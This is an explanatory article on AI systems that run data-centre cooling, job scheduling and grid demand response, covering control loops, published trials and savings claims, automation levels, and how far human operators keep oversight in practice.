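# Handing the operation of data centres and other infrastructure to AI, and what becomes of human oversight

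## What it means for an AI to run infrastructure

A data centre is a building full of servers, together with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them working. Staff and conventional automation have run these buildings for decades. Some operators now give part of the work to AI software that sets cooling temperatures, chooses which machine runs which computing job, shifts electricity use to other times of day or traces the cause of a fault. An AI manager is an AI system that chooses operating actions of this kind, whether or not a person must approve them. It may be given operational control, which is the power to change how a running system behaves. A company can hand over this power and still design the system and set its goals.

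### One cooling decision, from sensor to valve

In a typical large cooling plant, a chiller (an industrial refrigeration machine) cools water, pumps push it through coils inside air handling units, and fans blow air over the coils to whatever needs cooling. Many data centres use this equipment. Someone has to decide how cold the water should be. Colder water makes it easier to hold the right temperature inside the building, as *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, but it makes the chiller work harder. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated such a plant for an office building in Brisbane and searched for the water temperature that used the least energy. It was about 7.75 °C when there was less than 250 kW of heat to remove, and about 5.6 °C when there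 was more than 400 kW.

The best water temperature changes because warmer water makes the chiller more efficient but makes the pump and fans use more power. Each degree of warming improves the chiller's efficiency by roughly 3%. But warmer water picks up less heat per litre, so the pump has to move more of it. Pump power rises with about the cube of the flow, so 10% more flow takes about a third more power. Above about 8 °C, the simulated pump was already at full speed and the fans had to make up the difference, with a similar cubic rise in power. The best setting is hard to guess, and two common rules for adjusting the water temperature used slightly more energy in this plant than leaving it at 6.67 °C all week.

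Suppose the load climbs from 240 kW to 410 kW one afternoon. Sensors report the change, and a supervisory program works out that 5.6 °C is now the better temperature for the water leaving the chiller. It sends the chiller that number as a setpoint, which *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) defines as the target value for a closed-loop controller to achieve. The chiller's own controller compares the setpoint with the water's actual temperature and drives the compressor harder until the two match. Colder water then reaches the air handling units. When the air coming off the coils cools below its own target temperature, a controller there closes the water valve a little, and the sensors report again.

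This repeated cycle of measuring, choosing an action and carrying it out is called a control loop. In the example, a slow loop picks the water temperature, and two faster loops hold the water and the air at their targets.

The fast loops are usually simple. The standard design, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, computes its output from the error *e*, the gap between the measurement and the setpoint:

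output = K₁ × *e* + K₂ × (*e* added up over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of *e*)

In *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a data centre controller can change fan speeds and valve openings. It measures air pressure differences, the temperature of the cold aisle from which the servers draw their air, and the temperature of the air entering and leaving each air handling unit. It cannot influence the servers' power draw or the temperature of the incoming water, which are treated as disturbances. An engineer tunes the three constants in a PID controller to suit the machine, but the PID formula doesn't account for the cost of electricity or what other units are doing. According to the course slides *Data center cooling using model predictive control*, existing practice is to give each unit its own PID controller. These controllers act independently, and the room as a whole can end up in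 a suboptimal state.

A supervisor therefore sets the targets and leaves the controllers below to track them. According to Zhao and colleagues, it acts at intervals of minutes to hours. Every five minutes, the system that Luo and colleagues tested on two live sites read 50 measurements and returned 12 settings, some of them setpoints and others switches that turned equipment on or off. The building's management system then ran safety checks on each action and could alter it before it reached the machinery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the AI in this experiment did not replace the existing controllers, and that it handed the plant back to the ordinary programmed rules whenever it had no safe action available.

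A claim that AI "runs" a building's cooling may mean that AI picks the setpoints and older equipment does everything else. Picking the setpoints is still a great deal of operational control, because a PID controller will hold a bad setpoint as steadily as a good one.

### What else has to be run

Cooling is one job among several, and the others keep very different hours. The figures below are rough orders of magnitude, and sites vary.

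| Task | Typical decisions | Usual time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Switch to batteries, start generators, move demand to cheaper hours | Milliseconds for a break in supply; ten seconds or more to start a generator; hours for moving demand |
| Networks | Route traffic around a broken link, plan capacity | Milliseconds to seconds for rerouting; days or longer for capacity |
| Job placement | Pick a machine and a starting time for each computing job | Under a second for a small task; hours or days in the queue for a very large one |
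| Cooling | Move valves and fans, choose setpoints, start and stop chillers | Seconds for valves and fans; minutes to hours for setpoints |
| Repair | Find the fault, restart software, replace a part | Minutes for a restart; hours to days for a part |

When the power supply fails, no person can approve the switch to batteries, because servers tolerate a gap of perhaps twenty milliseconds. Fixed electrical equipment has handled that switch without AI for as long as data centres have existed. A technician with a replacement part, by contrast, has plenty of time to ask whether the diagnosis was right. The disagreement is over decisions in between, which a person could review individually but would rather not.

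How urgently a decision needs checking depends on the time to harm, which is the time between a wrong action or fault and damage that nobody can undo. The speed of the decision is a poor guide to this. A scheduler can put a job on the wrong machine in a few milliseconds, and nothing bad may follow for hours.

The tasks also interfere with one another, since computing jobs produce the heat that the cooling plant removes. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes learned systems that place jobs and set airflow together. These systems use a special mechanism to work on two time scales, because computing and cooling respond at different rates. The survey adds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. A system that manages both tasks would have more operational control than one that only supervises cooling, and its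 mistakes would be harder to trace to one subsystem.

### Three kinds of AI manager

"AI" covers several quite different pieces of software here, and they call for different kinds of checking.

A learned controller gets its rule for choosing actions, or its model of the plant, from data. Luo and colleagues trained neural networks on a plant's operating records to predict how much energy each possible combination of settings would use. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that since 2021 the company has used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to set how much air its fans supply. The software trains in a simulator instead of the building itself. Learned controllers are opaque because nobody can tell from the network's weights why it chose a setting. They are also narrow. The controller in the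 Luo experiment could send only those 12 settings, so engineers could set a permitted range for each one.

An optimiser takes a list of jobs, a set of machines, prices and constraints, and searches for the arrangement with the lowest cost or the shortest wait. Some optimisers write a schedule, such as which jobs run tonight and where. Others write the scheduling rule itself, which an ordinary scheduler then applies to every job that arrives. An engineer can read either one before it takes effect, but a rule is harder to check than a finite list of tonight's jobs, because it will also handle jobs that nobody has submitted yet and that its author (human or otherwise) may not have thought of.

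The newest kind is the operations agent, a language model with tools that let it inspect, and sometimes change, a running computer system. The most important distinction is whether the agent has write access, which is permission to change the system as well as read its state. An agent without write access can search logs and propose a repair, but one with it can do whatever its permissions allow, which may be far more than its task requires. There is also no short list of settings on which operators could place limits.

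In *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for controlling liquid cooling, a language model reviewed the state of the cooling system and took 13.49 seconds to write advice that included "increase cooling tower operation to a moderate level". That delay is acceptable for a cooling tower but would be far too long in a power failure. The advice is easier to read than a learned controller's output but vaguer, and someone still has to decide what number "moderate" stands for.

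### Levels of automation

Engineers had a vocabulary for sharing control with machines long before this software existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, where a distant operator and an onboard computer have to divide the work. Their scale of ten levels of automation became the standard reference. The table paraphrases the scale, and its right-hand column adds labels now used in the data-centre industry. Where each label belongs on the scale is a matter of judgement.

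| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | Does the work alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
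| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants | Out of the loop |

TechTarget's *AI operating models*, a trade-press guide, gives a data-centre example of each of three arrangements. With a human in the loop, AI recommends shutting down a rack of servers to save energy, and engineers must approve the shutdown. With a human on the loop, AI moves work between machines during congestion while operators watch their dashboards and can override it. An override is any human action that replaces or stops what the AI is doing. With the human out of the loop, AI adjusts the cooling from live sensor readings without human involvement.

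That last example shows that the lower boundary is not sharp. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's system, which also adjusts cooling from live sensor readings, as supervised by operators who can switch it off at any time. Both descriptions could be true of one plant. They differ in whether anyone is watching, which a list of permissions does not record.

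TechTarget has another category, "human-in-command", in which a chief information officer sets sustainability targets and AI places the computing work to meet them. This fits almost anywhere on the ten-level scale, even though it sounds like the most human-controlled arrangement. Setting a goal is not operational control, so the arrangement can fall near the bottom of the table.

A single scale also poorly describes a system that does all of the watching and none of the acting. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that can each be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An operations agent that reads every log and names the probable fault but has no write access scores high on the first two and low on the last. The cooling system in the Luo experiment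 scored high on all four, but only within one chiller plant.

Data-centre operators seem more willing to let AI analyse data than control equipment. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked owners and operators what they would allow an adequately trained AI system to do. Of the 613 who answered, 71% would let it analyse sensor data or rank alarms, and 65% would trust it with predictive maintenance. Only 31% would let it control equipment, for example by choosing setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Just 16% would let it automatically change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, up from 14%. These figures measure what respondents would permit, not what they already use, and the question did not specify a type of AI.

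The respondents may be too relaxed about the 71%. When an AI system ranks alarms, a person still makes every decision, but they work from the top of the system's list. If the system ranks the one important alarm fortieth, the person's authority to respond to it makes little difference.

### Control by permission and control in practice

An operator can formally hand control to a machine by changing a permission, so that a system that used to advise now acts. Google did this when it moved from AI recommendations that its staff carried out to direct AI control of cooling. A formal transfer has a date and a person who authorised it, and there may be a switch to reverse it.

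An AI can also gain control in practice without any change in its permissions. The system stays at level 5, where a person must approve each action, but the person approves whatever it proposes. This could easily happen because there is so much to check. An AI supervisor that runs every five minutes produces 288 proposals a day. At 12 settings each, a person would have to check 3,456 values against 50 changing measurements. Spending one minute on each proposal would take nearly five hours a day, including weekends, and a minute is little time to reconsider how a chiller plant should run. Few people would be likely to agree to this work, and Luo and colleagues did not ask anyone to do it.

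Nobody can tell from the approval log alone whether an operator is still reviewing the AI manager's proposals, because an operator who checks every proposal and finds them all sound leaves the same record as one who approves them all without reading. Their records would differ only when a proposal is wrong. At that point, it matters whether the operator has information that did not come from the AI manager, enough time to use it, and the ability to run the plant some other way.

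This predates AI. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs whose holders had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". These people formally control the plant, but it is less clear whether they control it in practice, since people with very little to do tend to lose attention and skill.

People can also remain firmly in charge of a cooling system that acts without asking anyone (level 7), if its permitted settings are narrow, a simpler controller is ready to take over, and the staff have practised using that controller. Whether a system needs approval to act is therefore weak evidence of whether people control it. Control has to be judged for each kind of AI manager and each kind of plant, by whether the people responsible can still tell when the machine is wrong and stop it before it does damage.

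## How AI systems control cooling

### From sensor readings to a setting

Luo and colleagues gave their controller one minute in every five to choose its next settings. Even with only four values for each continuously adjustable setting, there are about 10 million combinations. An engineer could not compare them all, and the programmed rules that normally run a chiller plant are not designed to.

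The controller begins with a snapshot of the plant's sensors. It then has to solve this problem:

choose *a* to minimise E(*s*, *a*)

subject to *a*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *a* ≤ *a*ₘₐₓ and T(*s*, *a*) ≤ Tₘₐₓ

Here *s* is the snapshot and *a* is one complete set of settings. E(*s*, *a*) is the plant's predicted average power use over the next 15 minutes if those settings take effect. The first condition keeps every setting within a permitted range, such as 4.4 to 11.1 °C for the water leaving a chiller. The second condition requires that T(*s*, *a*), the highest temperature predicted over the same 15 minutes, does not exceed Tₘₐₓ, the highest that the building's managers allow. Other readings, such as water flow, have similar limits. Software can guarantee the first condition by never proposing a setting outside the range, but it can only predict whether the second will hold, because the weather may change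 or the model may be wrong.

The limits on settings leave about 100,000 candidates. Ten neural networks, trained on the same records from different random starting points, predict the power use and temperatures that each candidate would produce. To allow for disagreement among the networks, the controller adds the spread of their predictions (one standard deviation) to the average. Suppose the water may not exceed 7.0 °C. A candidate with a predicted temperature of 6.8 °C and a spread of 0.3 °C counts as 7.1 °C and is rejected, while one at 6.9 °C with a spread of 0.05 °C is kept. From the remaining candidates, the controller chooses the one with the lowest predicted power use, again with the spread added. The building system then runs its safety checks on the chosen settings before passing them to the equipment.

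In about one cycle in twenty, the controller instead picked at random from the promising candidates, favouring the uncertain ones. These roughly 14 small experiments a day, on a plant that was cooling real buildings, produced data that ordinary operation could not. The old rules had held many settings nearly constant, so the first networks learned to predict energy use from the other sensor readings without using the settings. Such a network can have a low prediction error and still be useless for choosing an action. The engineers found the problem by testing the networks against known physics. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more power than running one. They then selected the networks' inputs by hand and trained them only on data from the AI's own operation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* makes a similar but broader criticism, that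 researchers rarely connect the accuracy of a prediction to the energy it saves.

People still made many of the decisions. Hand-written rules determined how many chillers to run, because a chiller should not switch on or off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. People also wrote the controller's operating limits, 59 on settings and 24 on sensor readings. Facility managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw one, but they had never needed to list them all in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that the plant was already taking under its ordinary rules.

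### Google's systems of 2016 and 2018

Luo and colleagues built on Google's cooling system, which only gave advice when it began in 2016. Gamble and Gao, who announced the change to direct control in 2018, report that the operators had learned from the advice, for instance to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But the operators also said that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The same announcement describes the new system as under the operators' expert supervision, although supervision was part of what they wanted to reduce.

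The 2018 system followed the same basic steps of prediction, filtering and choice, with thousands of sensors and billions of possible actions. Google listed eight safeguards:

1. Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety limits.
2. An automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI violates them.
3. A smooth transfer during that switch, to prevent sudden changes in the plant.
4. Two checks on each action, one against limits that the operators defined and another by the local control system.
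5. Constant communication between the AI, which runs in the cloud, and the plant.
6. Estimates of uncertainty, which rule out actions with low confidence.
7. Ordinary rules as a fallback controller, a simpler and trusted controller that takes over when the AI manager is switched off or fails.
8. A human override that is always available and takes precedence over the AI.

Several of these safeguards work only as well as the limits they enforce, and the Luo experiment showed that good limits are hard to write. If the limits wrongly allow an action and the networks assign it high confidence, the only safeguard left is the human override, which works only if someone notices that it is needed.

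Google reported a 12% improvement in cooling efficiency at launch and about 30% nine months later. It measured the electricity used per unit of cooling and compared this with the period before AI control. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data. Changes in weather, load or equipment may also have contributed, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of learning. Google had confined the AI to a narrow operating range for safety, which probably reduced the savings.

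The best-known figure is the 40% cut in cooling energy that Google reported from the 2016 recommendations. Jadhav and Liu (2026) recount this claim in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* and note that it later drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The 30% figure has the same weakness, since it comes from a company blog post. Both numbers may be true, but outsiders can't check them. Jadhav and Liu have more confidence in a 17.9% cost reduction that Google researchers documented for a different cooling controller in 2018.

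Sources also disagree about whether Google's 2018 system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it because there is no public primary source and the system might have used predictive control, in which a controller uses a model to forecast the results of possible actions and picks the best. Luo and colleagues describe Google's algorithm as similar to their own, which they call reinforcement learning but which also forecasts results and picks the best. *Data center cooling using model predictive control*, the paper behind the 17.9% figure, also calls its predictive controller an "RL agent".

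For someone supervising a plant, the label therefore matters less than whether the controller experiments on live equipment and how often it changes. The Luo controller experimented on live equipment, and its engineers retrained it every day, so an operator who understood its behaviour on Monday was supervising a slightly different controller by Friday.

### Tests with a comparison group

Rules improve when somebody tunes them, although Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's data-centre operators, said of the 2018 system, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." Somebody tuned the rules before the Luo experiment, so the AI was compared with a better set of rules than many buildings have.

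The experiment covered a chiller plant on a university campus and another in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, AI control alternated daily with rule-based control for three months. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after every changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under AI control, the campus plant used about 9% less energy and the mixed-use building's plant used 13% less. Sensor readings went outside their limits about as often as they did under the rules.

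These savings are well below Google's 30%, but the gap doesn't prove that Google exaggerated, because the plants and baselines differ too much. The savings are also averages, and the AI's advantage shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, probably because equipment running near its maximum leaves few settings to choose from. A cooling mistake is also likely to do damage soonest in those conditions.

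The AI set one chiller to 8.3 °C, although the limit on the shared supply pipe was 7.2 °C. The setting was correct because the chiller's own thermometer read about 1.1 °C higher than the one on the pipe, and the shared supply came out at 7.2 °C, as permitted. An operator who compared the setpoint with the limit would have seen an apparent fault and had good reason to override the AI.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reinforcement-learning controller in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. The controller learned entirely from past operating records, without experiments on the cooling system. It set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit directly, replacing the units' PID controllers. The data centre's operator at first let it control only 4 of the 11 units in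 a room, then 6, and finally all of them.

This controller also handled temperature limits differently, using a training penalty that stayed close to zero while the air was well below the limit and grew as the air became too warm. A large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh such a penalty. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes another system that first imitated an existing controller and then had its unsafe actions corrected, which led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did. Still, Zhan and colleagues observed no violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation with the penalty-trained controller.

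They report energy savings of 14–21% against the default PID controllers. In May, the AI controlled four units and saved 14–18% compared with PID runs made within days of the AI runs and under similar server loads. In October and November, it controlled every unit and saved 20–21%, but the PID figures for comparison still came from May, so some of the extra saving may reflect the season. In a longer test, the AI ran four units for two weeks and the PID controllers ran them for the next two. The AI was more efficient at every level of server load.

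The percentages also leave out the chillers that supply the cold water, counting only the energy used by the air units in the room. The AI tended to slow the fans and open the water valves wider, which shifts some of the work to the chillers, although the researchers expect the effect to be marginal. In one room, for every 100 kWh the servers used, the air units used about 4.4 kWh under PID control and 3.4 kWh when the AI controlled all of them. Global Data Solutions, which employs four of the co-authors, paid for part of the work, so an independent replication would be useful.

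On a test rig with 22 servers, two rival learned controllers saved energy but let the air exceed its temperature limit. An energy saving therefore means little unless the temperatures are reported with it.

A reported energy saving also means little without a description of the old settings. Jadhav and Liu simulated the cooling of Frontier, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Its pumps ran at fixed speeds, moving about 200 kg of water per second in winter and 350–400 kg in summer. The flow was 2.9 times the thermally safe minimum. In the simulation, standard optimisation without machine learning saved 20.4% of the energy by adjusting the flow alone. Adjusting the water temperature as well raised the saving to 27.8%, even with realistic limits on how quickly the equipment could change. A learned controller could have achieved a similar saving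 at Frontier, mostly because the old settings were so wasteful.

### Liquid-cooled AI clusters

Data centres built for AI increasingly use Frontier's design, in which coolant flows through the servers themselves. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says that researchers have often tested learned cooling on air-cooled sites instead, and that operators of the largest supercomputers would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser. Parker (2026), in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article for the chip-maker NVIDIA, claims that the company's latest servers need no fans and can run on coolant as warm as 45 °C. Coolant that warm can often shed its heat to outdoor air without a chiller, so a controller has less energy left to save, and keeping the temperature steady becomes a more valuable part of its job.

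Temperatures are hard to keep steady because an AI training job can take thousands of chips from idle to full power together within seconds. Phaidra (2026), which develops AI for cooling control, states in a press release that PID controllers act three to five minutes late because they respond only after the coolant warms up. Its own controller measures the electrical power going into the racks and changes the coolant settings before the heat fully arrives. Phaidra tested the method on an NVIDIA cluster that was training language models and on machines at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Phaidra claims that, compared with well-tuned PID controllers, its method cut the effective delay to under 10 seconds and reduced temperature overshoot by 75–80%.

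These are company figures, and nobody independent has confirmed them. The press release omits the number of tests and the size of the overshoot in degrees. A 75% cut matters much more if the original overshoot was 4 °C than if it was 0.4 °C. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from AI. Conventional controllers can also act on an early signal, which engineers call feed-forward control, so a fairer test would give the PID controller the same power readings.

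Operators now overcool their sites to leave a buffer against heat spikes. Phaidra argues that smaller spikes would let them safely run warmer water and use the saved power for computing. But the buffer also protects the site when a controller fails. Without it, a failure would cause harm sooner, and a PID controller taking over from a failed AI would have less margin than PID controllers have today.

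A coolant leak can leave even less time, and the automation for handling it is much simpler. NVIDIA Mission Control, software for operating AI data centres, connects the computing equipment to the building's management system. A November post by NVIDIA (2026) describes leak policies that each site can configure for a device, rack, row, room or building. These policies are fixed rules, not learned from data, that specify a response for each kind of leak. An earlier NVIDIA guide recommends the following responses for two of the company's server systems.

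| Fault | Automatic response | Task given to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Leak in a computing tray | The tray's own controller starts a shutdown timer | Inspect the tray |
| Leak in a network switch tray | Mission Control turns off the tray | Inspect the tray |
| Leak in a rack | The software cuts the rack's power and closes its coolant valves | None listed |
| Leak affecting a row | The building system cuts power to every rack in the row and stops its coolant distribution unit | None listed |
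| Sensor fault, including a false alarm | None | Inspect on site |

When Mission Control detects a leak in a rack, it immediately cuts the output of the rack's power supply and notifies the building system, which opens the circuit breakers and closes the valves. Under NVIDIA's *BCM MQTT Point Interface Specification*, the building system then reports that the rack's power and coolant are isolated. Repairs and the decision to restart presumably remain with people, although the guide's table does not list them.

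Sensor faults are the difficult case because a bad sensor may look just like a leak. Staff can inspect the sensor before anything shuts down only if the software has recognised the fault. Otherwise, a false alarm could stop a whole row of working machines. This is probably acceptable, because a rack without power or coolant flow is in a safe state, meaning it can be left that way without serious harm, while a wet rack with the power on is not.

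### What "outperforms" means

Companies and researchers who claim that AI outperforms existing cooling control usually compare it with fixed rules, PID controllers or the plant's own past performance, and seldom with skilled staff. Zhan and colleagues list control by human experts among the traditional methods, but the six methods they compared with their own on a test rig were all algorithms. Google could have tested its AI against its operators in 2016 by alternating weeks in which they followed the AI's recommendations with weeks in which they chose the settings themselves. Gamble and Gao report no such test.

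The AI would probably run a chiller plant more efficiently than human operators in routine conditions, since few people would adjust it 288 times a day. It is much less clear which would do better when a pump fails on the hottest afternoon of the year. Experienced staff may know things about the plant that aren't in its operating records, and a controller trained on normal days has few examples of such a failure in its training data.

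The published tests leave that question open because they took place mostly in normal conditions. Luo and colleagues ran theirs in the milder months between the hot and cold seasons. They also excluded the two hours after each changeover, which is reasonable for measuring energy but leaves out the data that would show how well one controller takes over from another. The Zhan experiment ran for 2,000 hours without a temperature violation, which is encouraging but amounts to only about twelve weeks. If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, a clean run of that length is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one a month.

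## How AI systems schedule computing work and balance power

### Packing jobs onto machines

A large data centre is a shared pool of machines. A program called a scheduler receives each computing job with a list of the processors and memory it needs, and picks a machine with enough of both. Computer scientists call this bin packing, because it resembles fitting items of different sizes into as few boxes as possible. No known fast method always finds the best arrangement, and the scheduler usually has to place each job without information about the next one, so it relies on a quick rule of thumb.

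Suppose machine A has 8 processors and 16 GB of memory free, and machine B has 4 processors and 32 GB. A job arrives that needs 4 processors and 8 GB, which either machine can hold. A rule that favours tight fits would choose B, because the job uses up B's processors exactly. That leaves B with 24 GB of memory that no other job can use, because B has no free processors. Engineers call this stranded capacity. If the next job needs 4 processors and 24 GB, it has to wait, even though the two machines together have 8 processors and 40 GB free. If the first job had gone to A, the second would have fitted on B.

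### A scheduling rule written by a language model

Google's scheduler, Borg, ranks machines with a scoring rule. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models found a better rule. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more proposals. For scheduling, the evaluator simulated Google's data centres using records of past workloads. Engineers then tested the winning rule on recent workloads not used in the search and deployed it across the company.

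For each machine, the rule uses *c*, the share of its free processors the job would take, and *m*, the share of its free memory it would take.

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

A higher score is better. In the example, the job would take half of A's processors and half of its memory, which gives a score of −3. It would take all of B's processors and a quarter of its memory, which gives −5.5. The rule therefore picks A and leaves B free for the job that needs more memory.

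An engineer can work out how the rule behaves with school algebra. The last two terms are smallest when *c* equals *m*, so the rule favours machines where the job would take the same share of the free processors as of the free memory. If a job needs almost no memory, *c*/*m* outweighs the other terms, and the rule picks the machine with the least free memory per free processor, where there is least memory to strand. The first two terms favour emptier machines. An engineer might ask whether that leaves enough machines completely empty for very large jobs, and could test this in the simulator.

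An engineer could not read a neural network that placed jobs directly the way they can read the written rule. They could test it on millions of past jobs and still not know what it would do with an unusual one, and after a bad placement they would have no line of code to correct. Google considered deep reinforcement learning for this task but preferred the written rule, which it claims performed better and was easier to interpret, debug and predict. One review of the rule also covers every placement that follows, whereas reviewing placements individually would be impractical because each takes a fraction of a second.

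The rule also has little control over operations, because Borg first excludes every machine that can't run the job and the rule only ranks the rest. A bad rule would mostly waste capacity until engineers restored the old one.

Google DeepMind reports that by May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year. By Google's own measurements, it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

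A short rule can still be hard to understand. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined packing rules written by FunSearch, an earlier Google system that also used a language model. One was a list of eleven if/then statements, several of which never affected the result. Another subtracted from each box's score the score of the box before it in the list, and the researchers needed several sets of experiments to find out what this did. They then wrote a simpler rule, with two adjustable numbers, that worked better. They also cite *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a benchmark in which many rules of this kind did poorly on problems unlike the ones used to develop them. Google's scheduling rule is clearer than either FunSearch rule, but AlphaEvolve fitted it to Google's past workloads, so it may do less well as the mix of jobs changes.

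Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives no newer figure for scheduling, but reports that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Another change cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Google built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into its next AI chips, although its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls the design counterintuitive. A counterintuitive circuit is less worrying than a counterintuitive scheduling rule, because chip designers can verify that a new circuit gives the same outputs as the old one.

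### Cutting electricity use when the grid is short

A data centre's electricity use also depends on which jobs it runs and when. A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and it comes closest to running short during a few hours each year, such as hot afternoons when air conditioners are on. A data centre can help in those hours by switching to batteries or generators, sending work to another region or doing less work.

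Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) tested the last option in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, using software from the start-up Emerald AI. The software can slow the chips by lowering their power limit, pause a job after saving its progress, or let the job continue on fewer chips. Each job has a label that sets how much of its average speed it may lose during a power reduction of several hours.

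| Label | Permitted loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None |
| Flex 1 | Up to 10% |
| Flex 2 | Up to 25% |
| Flex 3 | Up to 50% |

A learned model predicts how each measure would affect a job's power use and speed. The software then looks for a combination that meets the grid's request and keeps every job within its limit. It can spread the slowdown across all the flexible jobs or concentrate it on the most flexible ones. Nobody approves each change, so people control the system mainly by setting the labels and the terms of the power cut in advance. Mistakes usually do little harm to the job's owner, because a paused job is safe if its progress has been saved.

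The trial took place in May 2025 at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, on 256 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing). Two local utilities helped set the terms. The cluster had to use 25% less power than its average for three hours, take 15 minutes to ramp down and up, and avoid a surge afterwards. It met these terms on both test days. Colangelo and colleagues ran 33 experiments covering 212 jobs, and report that the software met every power target without slowing any job beyond its limit.

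Each GPU normally draws up to about 400 W, so the whole set could draw about 100 kW and the cut was at most 25 kW, roughly the power needed to air-condition a handful of houses. The researchers measured only the GPUs' power. The power used by cooling, networks and other processors may not have fallen by the same proportion, so the cut at the electricity meter was probably less than 25%. The researchers had also chosen the jobs and profiled each one beforehand, which a commercial site could not always do with its customers' work. Ten of the fifteen authors worked for Emerald AI.

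The method also depends on having enough work that can wait. In one of the trial's four mixes of jobs, 14 of the 32 servers ran jobs labelled Flex 0. If all the servers draw similar power, the other 18 would have to cut their power use by 44% to bring the total down by 25%. A site that mostly answers live requests from users could cut even less unless it could send the requests elsewhere. According to the company announcement *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex* (Latitude Media), Emerald has since tested moving such work between regions and has sustained a power reduction through a 24-hour simulated emergency.

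A later trial near London made deeper power cuts on a smaller cluster. NVIDIA describes five days of tests on 96 of its newer GPUs. Transport and Energy's *AI infrastructure demonstration aims to prove flexibility* (2026) reports that the cluster cut its power use by up to 40% and reached the requested level each time, without affecting critical work. A second-hand summary, Particle.news' *UK Trial Shows AI Data Centers Can Cut Power on Demand*, adds that one 30% cut took 30 seconds.

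The first large test should be Aurora, a 96 MW data centre in Virginia with almost a thousand times the power of the Phoenix cluster. In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported that it would open in the first half of 2026. By March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that it would open later in the year, once a series of pilots had succeeded.

Data-centre companies want this to work because grid connections are scarce. According to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, the London results will inform rules under which flexible sites could get larger connections sooner. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that the United States could connect up to 100 GW of new data centres without extensive new power stations or lines, if those centres could cut their power use by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. (They describe this as far less than 1% of the time, but 200 hours is 2.3%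 of a year.) Grid planners would then depend on the software when the grid was under most strain. A failure in a trial like the one in Phoenix would have little effect, but if the software failed at many sites the size of Aurora on the same afternoon, the grid operator might have to cut off other customers.

### Inside the grid control room

Grid operators already depend on machines for their fastest decisions. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and, if the readings indicate a fault, opens a circuit breaker, often within a tenth of a second. Automatic generation control works over seconds. It calculates how far a region is out of balance and signals power stations to produce more or less. In simplified form:

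imbalance = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + *b* × (actual frequency − target frequency)

Suppose a region should be exporting 200 MW but is exporting only 150, and the grid's frequency has fallen from 60 Hz to 59.98 Hz. If the region's constant *b* is 500 MW per hertz, the imbalance is −50 − 10 = −60 MW, and its power stations receive a signal to produce 60 MW more. Nothing in this calculation is learned from data, and an engineer can check it by hand.

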